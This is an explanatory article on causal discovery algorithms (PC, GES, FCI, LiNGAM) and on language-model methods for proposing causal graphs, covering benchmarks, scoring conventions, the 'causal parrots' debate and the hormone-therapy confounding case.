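# Automated causal discovery with language-model agents, and the limits of inferring causes from text

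## What separates a cause from a correlation, and how much can data alone show?

Causal discovery means working out which variables in a system cause which others, usually from records of how they vary together rather than from experiments. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have built algorithms for it since about 1990. More recently, researchers have had language models run those algorithms, and in some systems the model also proposes causal links of its own. A language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to predict text. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, calling tools, running code or exchanging messages with other models.

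In a demonstration in *CausalAgent* (Zhu, Chen and Cai, 2026), a user uploads sachs.csv, which contains measurements of 11 proteins and lipids from human immune cells, and asks for a causal analysis. One agent checks the table. Another chooses a statistical procedure, the PC algorithm, and runs it. A third turns the resulting diagram into a report, which proposes the proteins Akt and PKA as master regulators and priority targets for drug studies. The user then asks how the protein Erk would change if someone intervened on the protein Mek. The system answers using the results of the analysis and "domain priors", meaning background beliefs about the biology.

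A laboratory might spend money on the strength of such an arrow, yet the arrow often rests on a mixture of data analysis and a language model's judgment. *Causal-Copilot* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reruns its analysis on resampled data to see how often each arrow reappears. A language model then reviews the arrows of middling confidence and may restore, delete or reverse them according to what seems plausible, but it may not overrule the high-confidence ones. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) objects to this kind of blending, arguing that once the graph exists, nobody can easily tell whether a given arrow reflects the dataset, common beliefs in the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented mechanism.

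Judging that dispute requires some idea of what the data could have shown on their own. Data alone can show more about causes than the slogan "correlation is not causation" suggests, but much less than a complete causal diagram.

### Arrows, equations and interventions

A causal graph, technically a directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. It has no loops, so nothing in it can cause itself, even indirectly. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If a new variable lies between a cause and its effect, two arrows through that variable may replace the original one.

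A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and, usually, random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, leaving out the noise. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times a variable for meat on the grill (1 if there is some, 0 if not).

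An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has set the flame without touching the knob or the igniter. In the model, a fixed value replaces the equation for the flame, and every other equation stays the same. On the graph, the arrows into the flame disappear and the arrows out of it remain, so the flame still cooks the meat but has no effect on the knob. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. A randomised trial is also an intervention, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug, and education, insurance and other usual influences no longer affect that choice.

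A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The encyclopedia's example is a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. In this example, she has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she does not. If she made herself eat one or abstain, her chance of a migraine would be 26% either way.

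A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it works in the opposite direction, because knowing its value can make two independent causes dependent. Whether the gas is on may be unrelated to whether anyone pressed the igniter, but a cook who sees that the gas is on and the flame is off can infer that nobody pressed it.

### Three causal stories with the same correlations

Take three variables X, Y and Z, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the truth is a chain, X → Y → Z:

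Y = 0.8X + noise
Z = 0.5Y + noise

X and Y then correlate at 0.8, Y and Z at 0.5, and X and Z at the product of the two, 0.4. Now suppose the truth is a fork, X ← Y → Z, in which Y drives both of the others:

X = 0.8Y + noise
Z = 0.5Y + noise

The correlations are again 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), those three numbers determine the joint distribution, so no sample of any size could distinguish the two causal explanations. The reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z, fits just as well.

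The chain and the fork predict different results when someone intervenes to change X. In the chain, raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.8 and Z by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same change in the fork leaves Z unchanged, because the intervention cuts the only arrow connecting X to the other variables.

| True graph | Correlations XY, YZ, XZ | Raise X by 1: change in Z | Raise Y by 1: change in X | Raise Y by 1: change in Z |
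|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain X → Y → Z | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fork X ← Y → Z | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reversed chain X ← Y ← Z | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Collider X → Y ← Z | 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment on X can identify the chain but cannot distinguish the fork from the reversed chain. An experiment on Y can distinguish all three, so an agent that can run experiments still has to choose the right experiment.

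The chain, the fork and the reversed chain share a pattern of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one does not help predict the other. In all three graphs, X and Z are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of Y. All the causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, and tests of independence cannot tell them apart.

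In a collider, X and Z both cause Y. With the same strengths, 0.8 and 0.5, X and Z are uncorrelated overall, but they correlate at about −0.77 among cases with the same value of Y. No other arrangement of those two links produces this pattern. Nearly everything that independence tests can establish about causal direction starts with finding a collider.

The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes. One graph has no links and is a class by itself. Six have one link, and they form three classes of two because the link could point either way. Twelve have two links. Three of these are colliders, each alone in its class, and the other nine form three classes of three, like the trio above. The last six have all three links and form a single class, so the data can't show the direction of any of their links.

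The number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives 543 graphs for four variables and about 3.2 × 10^22, too many to check one by one, for the eleven variables in sachs.csv.

### How the PC algorithm works

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, avoids the enumeration by starting with a link between every pair of variables and removing a link when the data indicate that its two variables are independent, either outright or conditional on other variables. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines) describes the algorithm in full. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates it with a graph in which X and Y both cause Z, and Z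 causes W.

1. Link every pair of variables. Four variables make six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent outright. X and Y are, which leaves five.
3. Remove the link between any two variables that become independent given one of their neighbours, then given two of them, and so on. Z separates W from X and also from Y, which leaves X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W. Keep a record of which variables did the separating.
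4. Look for colliders. Wherever A–B–C hang together with no link between A and C, check whether B helped to separate A from C. If it did not, B is a collider. X and Y were independent without any help from Z, so the arrows are X → Z ← Y.
5. Propagate. If the link Z–W pointed at Z, then X, Z and W would form another collider, and step 4 would have found it. So Z → W.

In this case the algorithm recovers every arrow, but on the chain X → Y → Z it recovers none. Step 3 removes the link between X and Z because they are independent given Y. Step 4 finds that Y is not a collider, since conditioning on Y separated X and Z, and the algorithm correctly stops at X–Y–Z with no arrowheads. Spirtes and his colleagues insist that when the evidence cannot distinguish between hypotheses, a search should return all of them, since a single graph misleads the user. PC therefore returns a diagram, called a CPDAG,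 that may mix arrows with plain links and represents a whole equivalence class. Zheng and colleagues worry that an agent's fluent explanation can make such a diagram sound more definite than it is.

The order of the tests matters in practice because conditioning on more variables splits the data into smaller cells. With 37 variables of three values each, testing whether two are independent given all the rest would spread the sample over 3^35 combinations, about 5 × 10^16, nearly all of them empty. PC tests small conditioning sets first and draws them only from the two variables' neighbours, so on a sparse graph it seldom needs large ones.

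### What PC takes for granted

Given unlimited data, PC converges on the true equivalence class if three assumptions hold. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects once its direct causes are known. Faithfulness means that there are no independences beyond those the graph implies. The measured variables must also have no hidden common causes. With finite data, the sample must be large enough for the independence tests to give correct results. Spirtes and colleagues call these a strong set of assumptions "that is often not met in practice", and add, fairly, that most causal models in medicine and the social sciences need assumptions at least as strong.

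Faithfulness is the least intuitive of these, and it can fail even in a small extension of the chain. If X → Y → Z keeps its strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 but gains a direct arrow from X to Z with strength −0.4, the two routes from X to Z cancel exactly, and X and Z are uncorrelated. PC then removes the link between them in step 2 without conditioning on Y, and so returns X → Y ← Z. This result omits the true arrow from X to Z and reverses the one from Y to Z, and the user can't tell from the output that either is wrong.

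The standard defence is that exact cancellation would be a fluke. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains that, for a given graph, in the Gaussian case among others, the parameter values that produce it have zero volume among all possible values. But a finite sample cannot distinguish an exact cancellation from a close one. If the direct effect were −0.38, the correlation between X and Z would be 0.02, and in 1,000 cases chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03. Guarantees for real samples therefore need the stronger assumption that every dependence exceeds some minimum size. Near-cancellations are not rare, and in the simulations of *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), the share of parameter values that come close to violating faithfulness rose significantly as the links formed more closed loops. In practice,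 as Glymour and colleagues point out, faithfulness by itself yields no error probabilities for a given sample size and no confidence intervals for the graph.

In the experience of Spirtes and colleagues, removing links has proved much more reliable than orienting them, because one mistaken collider spreads wrong arrowheads through the rest of the graph. The arrow directions, which anyone planning an intervention wants to know, are therefore the least reliable part of the output.

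### GES, FCI and LiNGAM

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) replaces the yes-or-no tests with a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. It starts from an empty graph, adds whichever arrow improves the score most until none does, and then removes arrows in the same way. Throughout, it works with equivalence classes instead of single graphs. Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that a two-phase search of this kind finds the right class in the limit of a large sample. GES makes nearly the same assumptions as PC, including that there are no hidden common causes, but the two may disagree on a finite sample. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) introduced a variant that was faster and more accurate than the original.

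FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Suppose that X causes Y, that W causes Z, and that an unmeasured U causes both Y and Z. The independence tests find the links X–Y, Y–Z and Z–W, and identify both Y and Z as colliders. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at each end of the Y–Z link, which indicates an unmeasured common cause. It puts small circles at the X and W ends of the other links to mark them as undetermined. X may cause Y, share a hidden cause with it, or both, and no method that relies only on conditional independence can determine which. Once hidden causes are possible, even the collider X → Y ← Z is in the same equivalence class as a graph in which X does not affect Y and the two share a hidden cause. FCI can sometimes rule out a confounder. In the four-variable example above, X and W were independent given Z, whereas a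 hidden common cause of Z and W would have kept them dependent.

LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, makes stronger assumptions and can therefore draw stronger conclusions. It needs continuous variables, linear effects and independent noise terms (which excludes hidden common causes), and at most one of those noise terms can be Gaussian, or bell-shaped. Under those conditions the data determine the whole graph, including the direction of every arrow. For example, let X and the noise each be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + noise. For any value of X, the values of Y spread over a band of the same width. But the spread of X depends on Y. When Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, but when Y is 2, X must be exactly 1. The leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause only in the true causal direction. With noise like this, we could distinguish the chain from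 the fork. The asymmetry weakens as the noise gets closer to Gaussian, and Glymour and colleagues leave open whether real errors are typically non-Gaussian enough. According to *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), LiNGAM also performs worse on datasets that violate its linearity assumption.

Knowledge from outside the data can also settle an arrow's direction. If X happened before Y and Y before Z, the chain from X to Y to Z is the only graph in its class that remains possible. Pearl proved more generally that the probabilities determine a unique graph, given the time order of the variables, no hidden causes and some milder conditions. Analysts already use such knowledge. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes how discovery methods can forbid or require particular arrows based on theory or timing. A language model trained on a great deal of biology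 or medicine seems to be an easy source of this knowledge, which is much of its appeal here.

### Scoring a proposed graph

Researchers score a proposed graph by comparing it with a reference graph, which the benchmark treats as correct. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) defines the common measures, which are precision (the share of proposed arrows that are in the reference), recall (the share of the reference's arrows that were proposed) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn the proposed graph into the reference. A higher F1 or a lower distance means a closer match.

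The four-variable graph from earlier has the arrows X → Z, Y → Z and Z → W. If a system proposes X → Z, Z → Y, Z → W and X → W, two of its four arrows are correct, so precision is 0.5. It has found two of the three true arrows, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. The structural Hamming distance is 2, because one arrow is reversed and one is extra.

Those figures depend on conventions that differ between papers. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) counts a reversal as one operation, as here; counting it as a removal plus an addition would make the distance 3. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) counts a proposed link as correct if it exists in the reference graph, whichever way it points, which raises the F1 of the same proposal from 0.57 to 0.86. Yet because of the reversed arrow,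 anyone relying on the proposed graph would wrongly expect that changing Y does not affect Z or W, and that changing Z affects Y. Structural intervention distance, a less common measure, counts the pairs of variables for which a graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention.

The 2023 paper's random-guessing baseline puts the variables in a random order and keeps each possible arrow with probability one half. On a graph with eight variables and eight arrows, it scores an F1 of roughly 0.36 when direction is ignored and 0.18 when it must be correct.

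### The benchmark graphs

The standard test graphs come from bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a public collection of networks that specify probabilities as well as arrows, so anyone can generate data from a known graph. The collection includes Cancer and Earthquake (five variables and four arrows each), Asia (eight variables and eight arrows), Sachs (11 and 17), Child (20 and 25) and Alarm (37 and 46).

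Benchmark networks such as Asia have been public for years, so a language model may have memorised them. They also have quirks. Asia encodes a medical story from 1988 in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and bronchitis, a visit to Asia raises the risk of tuberculosis, and any of the three diseases may cause shortness of breath. One variable is fully determined by others, which violates the faithfulness assumption, and according to the documentation page for *asia*, standard learning algorithms cannot recover the true structure. A language model could therefore outperform those algorithms on this graph just by having read the story.

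The Sachs data come from real cells that researchers had treated with various chemicals, and experts provided the reference graph. Glymour and colleagues report that reanalyses of the data have generally failed to recover that graph. One of the closer attempts also used the knowledge that the treatments came from outside the cell, but it still missed the well-established arrow from Mek to Erk. The user in the CausalAgent demonstration asked about this same arrow. If the system predicted that Erk would respond to Mek, the prediction may have come from something other than the data table.

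## How does a language model propose a causal graph, and what is its answer evidence of?

A language model can suggest whether Mek affects Erk or Erk affects Mek from the names alone, without opening sachs.csv, because its training text includes a great deal of cell biology. Researchers have built whole causal graphs from such answers. These researchers differ in what they ask, how often they ask it, and whether they give the model documents to read.

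### Asking about every pair

The simplest method takes the variables two at a time. Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, print a template for this, which for Mek and Erk would read roughly as follows:

> Mek and Erk are proteins in human immune cells. Which is most likely?
> A. Changing Mek causes a change in Erk.
> B. Changing Erk causes a change in Mek.
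> C. Neither has a causal effect on the other.

A program draws an arrow from Mek to Erk if the model answers A, the reverse arrow if it answers B, and no arrow if it answers C, then moves on to the next pair. Eleven variables make 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs, so the model answers 55 questions, all without being given any measurements.

Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan made this approach well known in 2023 with *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. One of their main tests used the Tübingen collection of about a hundred pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods such as LiNGAM try to infer the causal direction from the shape of each pair's data. Kıcıman and his colleagues gave the models only the variable names and asked which direction was more likely. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, chose correctly for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage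 points better than the best earlier method. They also asked about every pair in a 12-variable graph of Arctic sea ice. They proposed using the models in place of the human expert who would otherwise draw the graph, but warned that the models sometimes failed unpredictably.

The 97% score measures only whether the model gets the direction right. Each pair in the collection has a cause and an effect, so guessing would get about half of them right, and the test can't show whether a model recognises two variables with no causal link. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that the people who assembled the collection do not guarantee its answers. It also highlights pair 85, which matches the week when a cow's milk was measured with the milk's protein content. This pair can be answered without knowing anything about cows, because milk cannot change the date. The collection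 may also have been in GPT-4's training text.

*Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, including Sharma, 2023) describes a deeper problem with using this method for whole graphs. Suppose that smoking damages the lungs and lung damage leads to respiratory disease. An expert who hears only "smoking" and "respiratory disease" will rightly say that one causes the other, and the program will draw an arrow that doesn't belong in a graph that includes lung damage. This happens even if the expert knows everything. The program draws one extra arrow for every pair of variables in which one causes the other only indirectly. For the four-variable graph in the previous section (X → Z, Y → Z, Z → W), it would add two, X → W and Y → W. For a chain of 11 variables, a perfect expert would answer all 55 questions truthfully, and the program would draw 55 arrows where 10 belong.

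Real models also give contradictory answers. A model asked about each pair of variables separately can answer that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, which forms a loop. On the Child network, which has 20 variables and 25 arrows, GPT-4's answers about pairs formed well over 10,000 loops.

### Asking for one variable's effects at a time

Jiralerspong and colleagues ask a language model for all the effects of a variable in one question, and work through the graph in breadth-first order. The bnlearn network Cancer, whose variables are pollution, smoking, cancer, a positive X-ray and shortness of breath, illustrates how the method works when the model answers well.

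1. Ask which variables none of the others affect. The model names pollution and smoking, and these start a queue.
2. Take the first variable in the queue and ask what it causes, listing the arrows accepted so far. Pollution causes cancer.
3. Check each proposed arrow and discard it if it would close a loop. Put any newly named variable at the end of the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. Smoking causes cancer, cancer causes the positive X-ray and the shortness of breath, and those two cause nothing on the list.

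This takes six questions, whereas asking about every pair takes ten. The difference grows with the number of variables. For 221 variables, this method takes at most 222 questions instead of 24,310.

Using only names and descriptions, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, 0.46 on Child, and 0.35 on a graph of nerve damage and pain with 221 variables and 770 arrows. With 10,000 records, GES reached 0.82 on Asia and 0.58 on Child, but it was impractical on the pain graph, where PC stayed below 0.1. Asia is also the graph most likely to have been described in GPT-4's training data. The F1 of 0.35 on the pain graph implies that about 190 of the 331 arrows GPT-4 proposed were correct, so it missed three quarters of the true ones. Jiralerspong and colleagues tried four settings for the randomness of the model's output and reported the best, which inflates the scores a little.

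Adding correlations from 10,000 records to the prompt raised the F1 of breadth-first questioning from 0.46 to 0.63 on Child but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.89 on Asia. With the same correlations added to questions about pairs of variables, GPT-4 proposed 86 arrows for Child, and its F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.25.

The check for loops guarantees a valid graph but not a correct one, because it keeps whichever arrow came first. If the model mistakenly starts from the positive X-ray and lists cancer as its effect, the program will later reject the true arrow from cancer to the X-ray. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025), which builds on the method, adds that the method still explores all pairs uniformly.

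### Asking only for an order

Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking the model only for a causal order, a list in which every cause comes before its effects, instead of a full graph. Smoking comes before respiratory disease whether or not lung damage is on the list, so the confusion between direct and indirect effects no longer matters. A perfect expert who answers questions about pairs of variables always produces a correct order, even when the graph drawn from the same answers has dozens of extra arrows.

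To estimate a treatment's effect from records, analysts compare treated and untreated cases that are alike in other respects, which is called adjustment. If there are no hidden common causes, analysts need only a causal order to choose what to adjust for, because they can safely adjust for everything that comes before the treatment in that order.

Vashishtha and colleagues get the order by asking the model about three variables at a time and telling it not to create a loop among them. Eleven variables form 165 such groups, and each pair appears in nine of them, so the method can take a vote on each pair. A stronger model breaks ties, and a final step removes any remaining loops by dropping the arrows with the most divided votes.

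| Variables | Questions: every pair | Questions: breadth-first, at most | Questions: every group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 55 | 12 | 165 |
| 20 | 190 | 21 | 1,140 |
| 221 | 24,310 | 222 | 1,774,630 |

When GPT-3.5 was asked about pairs of variables on Child, its answers produced thousands of loops and a structural Hamming distance of 177. Asking about groups of three variables produced no loops and a distance of 28. That is still a poor graph, since proposing no arrows at all would have scored 25, but the order was nearly right, with only one of the 25 true arrows running against it. A model can avoid loops and still get the order wrong. Phi-3, a much smaller model, produced no loops on Child, but 17 of the 25 true arrows ran against its order, more than the 12 or 13 expected from a random order.

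An order also leaves out something that a decision usually depends on, which is whether the earlier variable affects the later one at all.

### Extracting causal statements from documents

Researchers can collect causal claims from documents instead of asking a model for them. A program finds sentences that state a cause, marks the phrases for the cause and the effect, merges phrases that name the same thing, and joins the resulting arrows. CauseNet is a large collection of this kind. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes it as storing claimed causal relations together with the sentences behind them, taken from Wikipedia and a crawl of the web. This is an advantage over a bare answer A, because a reader can look up the sentence and perhaps find the study it came from.

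Errors arise when causal claims from separate sentences are joined into a chain. The chain may describe nothing that happens, even if each sentence is true. Yamin and colleagues give an example that leads from fatigue to accidents to injury. Its first sentence is about tired workers in mines and factories. Its second says that accidents are a country's leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34. The two sentences share the word "accidents", but the second includes young children and isn't limited to accidents at work. Another chain in CauseNet leads from streambank erosion to higher prices.

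### What may lie behind an answer

Suppose the model picks A for Mek and Erk. Some of its training text may report experiments in which researchers blocked Mek with a drug and saw Erk's activity fall. Other text may report only that the two rise and fall together, perhaps with a phrase like "is linked to" that a later writer changed to "causes". People may also repeat a causal claim that nobody has studied. For an obscure pair, there may be no relevant text at all, so the model's answer can depend only on the names, some of which sound related.

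How much trust a model's answer deserves depends on what the answer is based on. A report of an experiment is evidence about interventions, a report of a correlation is compatible with a confounder, and a plausible pair of names is barely evidence of anything. The model outputs the letter A in all three cases, so the answer alone doesn't reveal its basis. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, because it can write a fluent account of a mechanism in each case.

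In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that the prompt can also supply the answer. If background material in the prompt states that a gene causes a disease, a model that draws that arrow has copied a known result. They suspect that carefully written prompts explain some of the good results in this literature.

Occasionally a model does not guess causal relations from variable names. The Earthquake network describes a house alarm that may prompt two neighbours, John and Mary, to telephone. When Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 about these variables, it replied that it had no information about John or Mary and could not answer. That reply is sensible, but it does not help reproduce the reference graph.

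A model's causal answers can still be useful. Someone who reads in a textbook that smoking causes lung cancer has learned a causal fact without running an experiment, and can act on it. A language model can pass on such facts as the textbook does. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that models have absorbed the patterns in which scientific writers state causes, and that these patterns track reality because the writers "understand that structure". This argument holds to the extent that the writers do understand it, and for many years a great many of those writing about hormone therapy did not.

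### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed tens of thousands of American nurses, reported in 1991 that the risk of major coronary disease among women currently taking oestrogen was a little over half that of women who had never taken it. Oestrogen also improves cholesterol levels, which provided a plausible mechanism. Many doctors came to believe that hormones protected the heart.

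The Women's Health Initiative tested this by randomly assigning about 16,600 American women to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. In 2002 the investigators stopped the trial early because the harms outweighed the benefits. Women on the hormones had developed about 29% more coronary heart disease than women on the placebo. Researchers still argue about whether the result differs for women who start hormones soon after the menopause, but the trial did not show the general protection that earlier papers had led people to expect.

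A confounder can easily produce such a pattern. In an invented example, half of all women are well off, and 2% of them develop heart disease, compared with 6% of the other women. Hormones have no effect on the disease. If 60% of the well-off women take hormones and 20% of the others do, then 3.0% of hormone users develop heart disease and 4.7% of non-users do, so hormones seem to cut the risk by more than a third. Analysts can correct for income if they have recorded it, but women who choose a preventive treatment may also differ in diet, exercise and how often they see a doctor.

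A person or machine with only the text available in 1995 would very likely say that hormones protect the heart, because the papers largely agree, come from respected groups, and are repeated in review articles. Reading more studies of the same kind would make the reader more confident but no more accurate, because a hundred studies of women who chose their own treatment can share one confounder. A model that had learned this literature perfectly would predict well what an expert would write next, but it would mislead a woman deciding whether to take hormones.

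A careful reader could have done better even in 1995, three years before a trial among women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit. The papers described observational studies, in which researchers had not assigned the treatment. That gave readers grounds for doubt, which a prompt that accepts only A, B or C discards. It would be more useful to ask what kind of study supports the arrow, and to check that the study exists.

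The usual scoring would also have failed to detect the error, because an arrow in a causal graph shows that one variable affects another but not whether it helps or harms. "Hormones prevent heart disease" and "hormones cause heart disease" both become the same arrow, so the 1995 answer would count as correct under a benchmark based on the 2002 trial, and so would its causal order.

A model trained today can give the corrected answer because its training data includes reports of the trial. On a question that no experiment has yet tested, the model is in the same position as the reader of 1995, and people most want causal discovery for such questions.

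### Are language models causal parrots?

Zečević and colleagues turned a similar thought into a general theory. They start from a theorem about what they call the causal hierarchy, according to which observations alone cannot determine what an intervention would do without added causal assumptions. The chain and the fork in the previous section, which have identical correlations, are an example. Language models get many causal questions right, which is surprising given the theorem, because they learn from text by observation alone.

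Zečević and colleagues' explanation is that text can itself contain causal assumptions. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on many mountains and running an algorithm such as LiNGAM, or by reading an encyclopedia article that says so.

To make this precise, they define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables hold facts about another structural causal model. In their example, chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes per head correlate at 0.79 across countries, and national wealth probably drives both. Let W be a variable in the meta model whose value is the causal graph, with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes. Observing W is then enough to answer a question about intervention in the model it describes. The graph has no arrow from chocolate to prizes, so forcing a country to eat more chocolate would not win it more prizes.

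They then conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact appeared in its training data and reciting it was the best way to reduce its training error. This would make the model a "causal parrot". They say they cannot prove the conjecture. A proof would have to trace how the causal facts got into the training text and show that reciting them gave the best answers by the training measure, which they think is close to impossible. They test only how well models answer.

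The results were inconsistent. They asked each question in five wordings, such as "Does X cause Y?" and "Are X and Y causally related?", and GPT-3's graph could change considerably with the wording. They also took about 16,600 cause–effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and turned each into sentences, adding a reversed copy labelled false. To decide whether to draw an arrow, a program found the sentence closest in meaning to the question and copied its label. This did about as well overall as asking GPT-3 directly. Its F1 score was higher than GPT-3's on a small graph about driving (0.61 against 0.11), where the database held a matching fact, and lower on one about health (0.28 against 0.47). A lookup can therefore match the model's overall performance, which fits the conjecture, but two procedures with similar scores may work differently.

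One of their own results fits the parrot description less well. They gave models short causal chains about made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg and asked what caused what. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly, and it cannot have been reciting memorized facts about invented things. Because the prompt stated the premises, this shows that GPT-4 could follow a causal chain, not that it could discover one. Even so, following a chain takes more than repeating text from the training data.

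Zečević and colleagues quote an early remark by Judea Pearl that language models are "castles in the air". By September 2023, however, he told the science writer Dana Mackenzie that he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observation cannot answer causal questions (Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. The old restrictions, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He compared this to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who learned from books themselves. But he also insisted that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own. He said it could solve a puzzle about a firing squad with some coaching, but would need the same coaching again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

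That last point can be tested by experiment, and the best case against it is in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (2025). Butkus and Kriegeskorte start by observing that a passive learner can still read text that describes interventions. Their example is Alice, who drinks from a bottle to see what will happen and shrinks.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte invented a small language for describing 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables and linear equations, and trained a GPT-style network to predict the next symbol. Some strings gave noisy data, usually after an intervention. Others gave solved counterfactual problems, which ask what a variable would have been if someone had intervened. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training strings included only data. The network still predicted the average counterfactual answers for those models with a mean error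 of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the same guess. Butkus and Kriegeskorte could also partly decode the equations from the network's internal activity. In the example they show, altering one equation in that activity moved the network's answers to the values implied by the altered equation.

The network had never seen those answers, so it could not have memorized them. Predicting the next symbol can produce something that works as a causal model, at least in a tiny world. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that a learner can pick up strategies for experimenting passively, especially with the help of explanations, although active learning can be much more effective.

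It is unclear how far this result carries over to ordinary text. In the invented language, every data string is a genuine sample, and a symbol marks whether someone set a value or only observed it. Medical prose has no such symbol. "Women on oestrogen had fewer heart attacks" could come from a trial or a survey, and a magazine repeating the claim usually doesn't say which. The experiment refutes the claim that this kind of training can never yield a causal model, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer about a particular drug came from one.

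### Does predicting words in order rule out causal knowledge?

Wu and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in the way language models work. A model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probability of each word given all the words before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph breaks up a joint distribution differently. Each variable depends only on its direct causes:

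P(X₁, …, X_n) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) · … · P(X_n | causes of X_n)

Wu and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which rain makes the ground wet and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know that the ground is wet, also knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. But a language model still uses the word "rained" when it predicts "walk carefully", because its predictions depend on every earlier word. They conclude that such a model has no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

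This doesn't follow. The first formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every joint distribution and every order of the variables, as Wu and colleagues themselves acknowledge. It therefore rules nothing out. And taking a variable into account is different from giving it any weight. In the chain X → Y → Z of the previous section, the correlations are 0.8 for X and Y, 0.5 for Y and Z, and 0.4 for X and Z. The best linear prediction of Z from both of the others gives them these weights:

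weight on Y = (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.5
weight on X = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

A model trained to predict Z from X and Y learns to ignore X. The reverse order works just as well, since predicting X from Z and Y gives a weight of 0.8 on Y and 0 on Z. In the order X, Z, Y, predicting Y puts nonzero weights on both X and Z, so the sparse structure is harder to see. But the joint distribution is the same, and the independence of X and Z given Y can still be calculated from it.

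The joint distribution cannot determine the direction of the arrows, because the fork has exactly the same correlations. This limit applies to the PC algorithm as much as to a language model, and it does not depend on word order.

The argument also confuses two kinds of variable, since the first formula is about words and the second is about events. How often "wet" follows "rained" in print is a fact about writers. The sentence "The ground was wet because it had rained" puts the effect first, but the word "because" still makes the causal direction clear. The variables are also out of causal order in the sample strings that Butkus and Kriegeskorte print, where V3 comes before V2 and V2 before V1, although causes always have lower numbers than their effects. Their network still learned the causal models.

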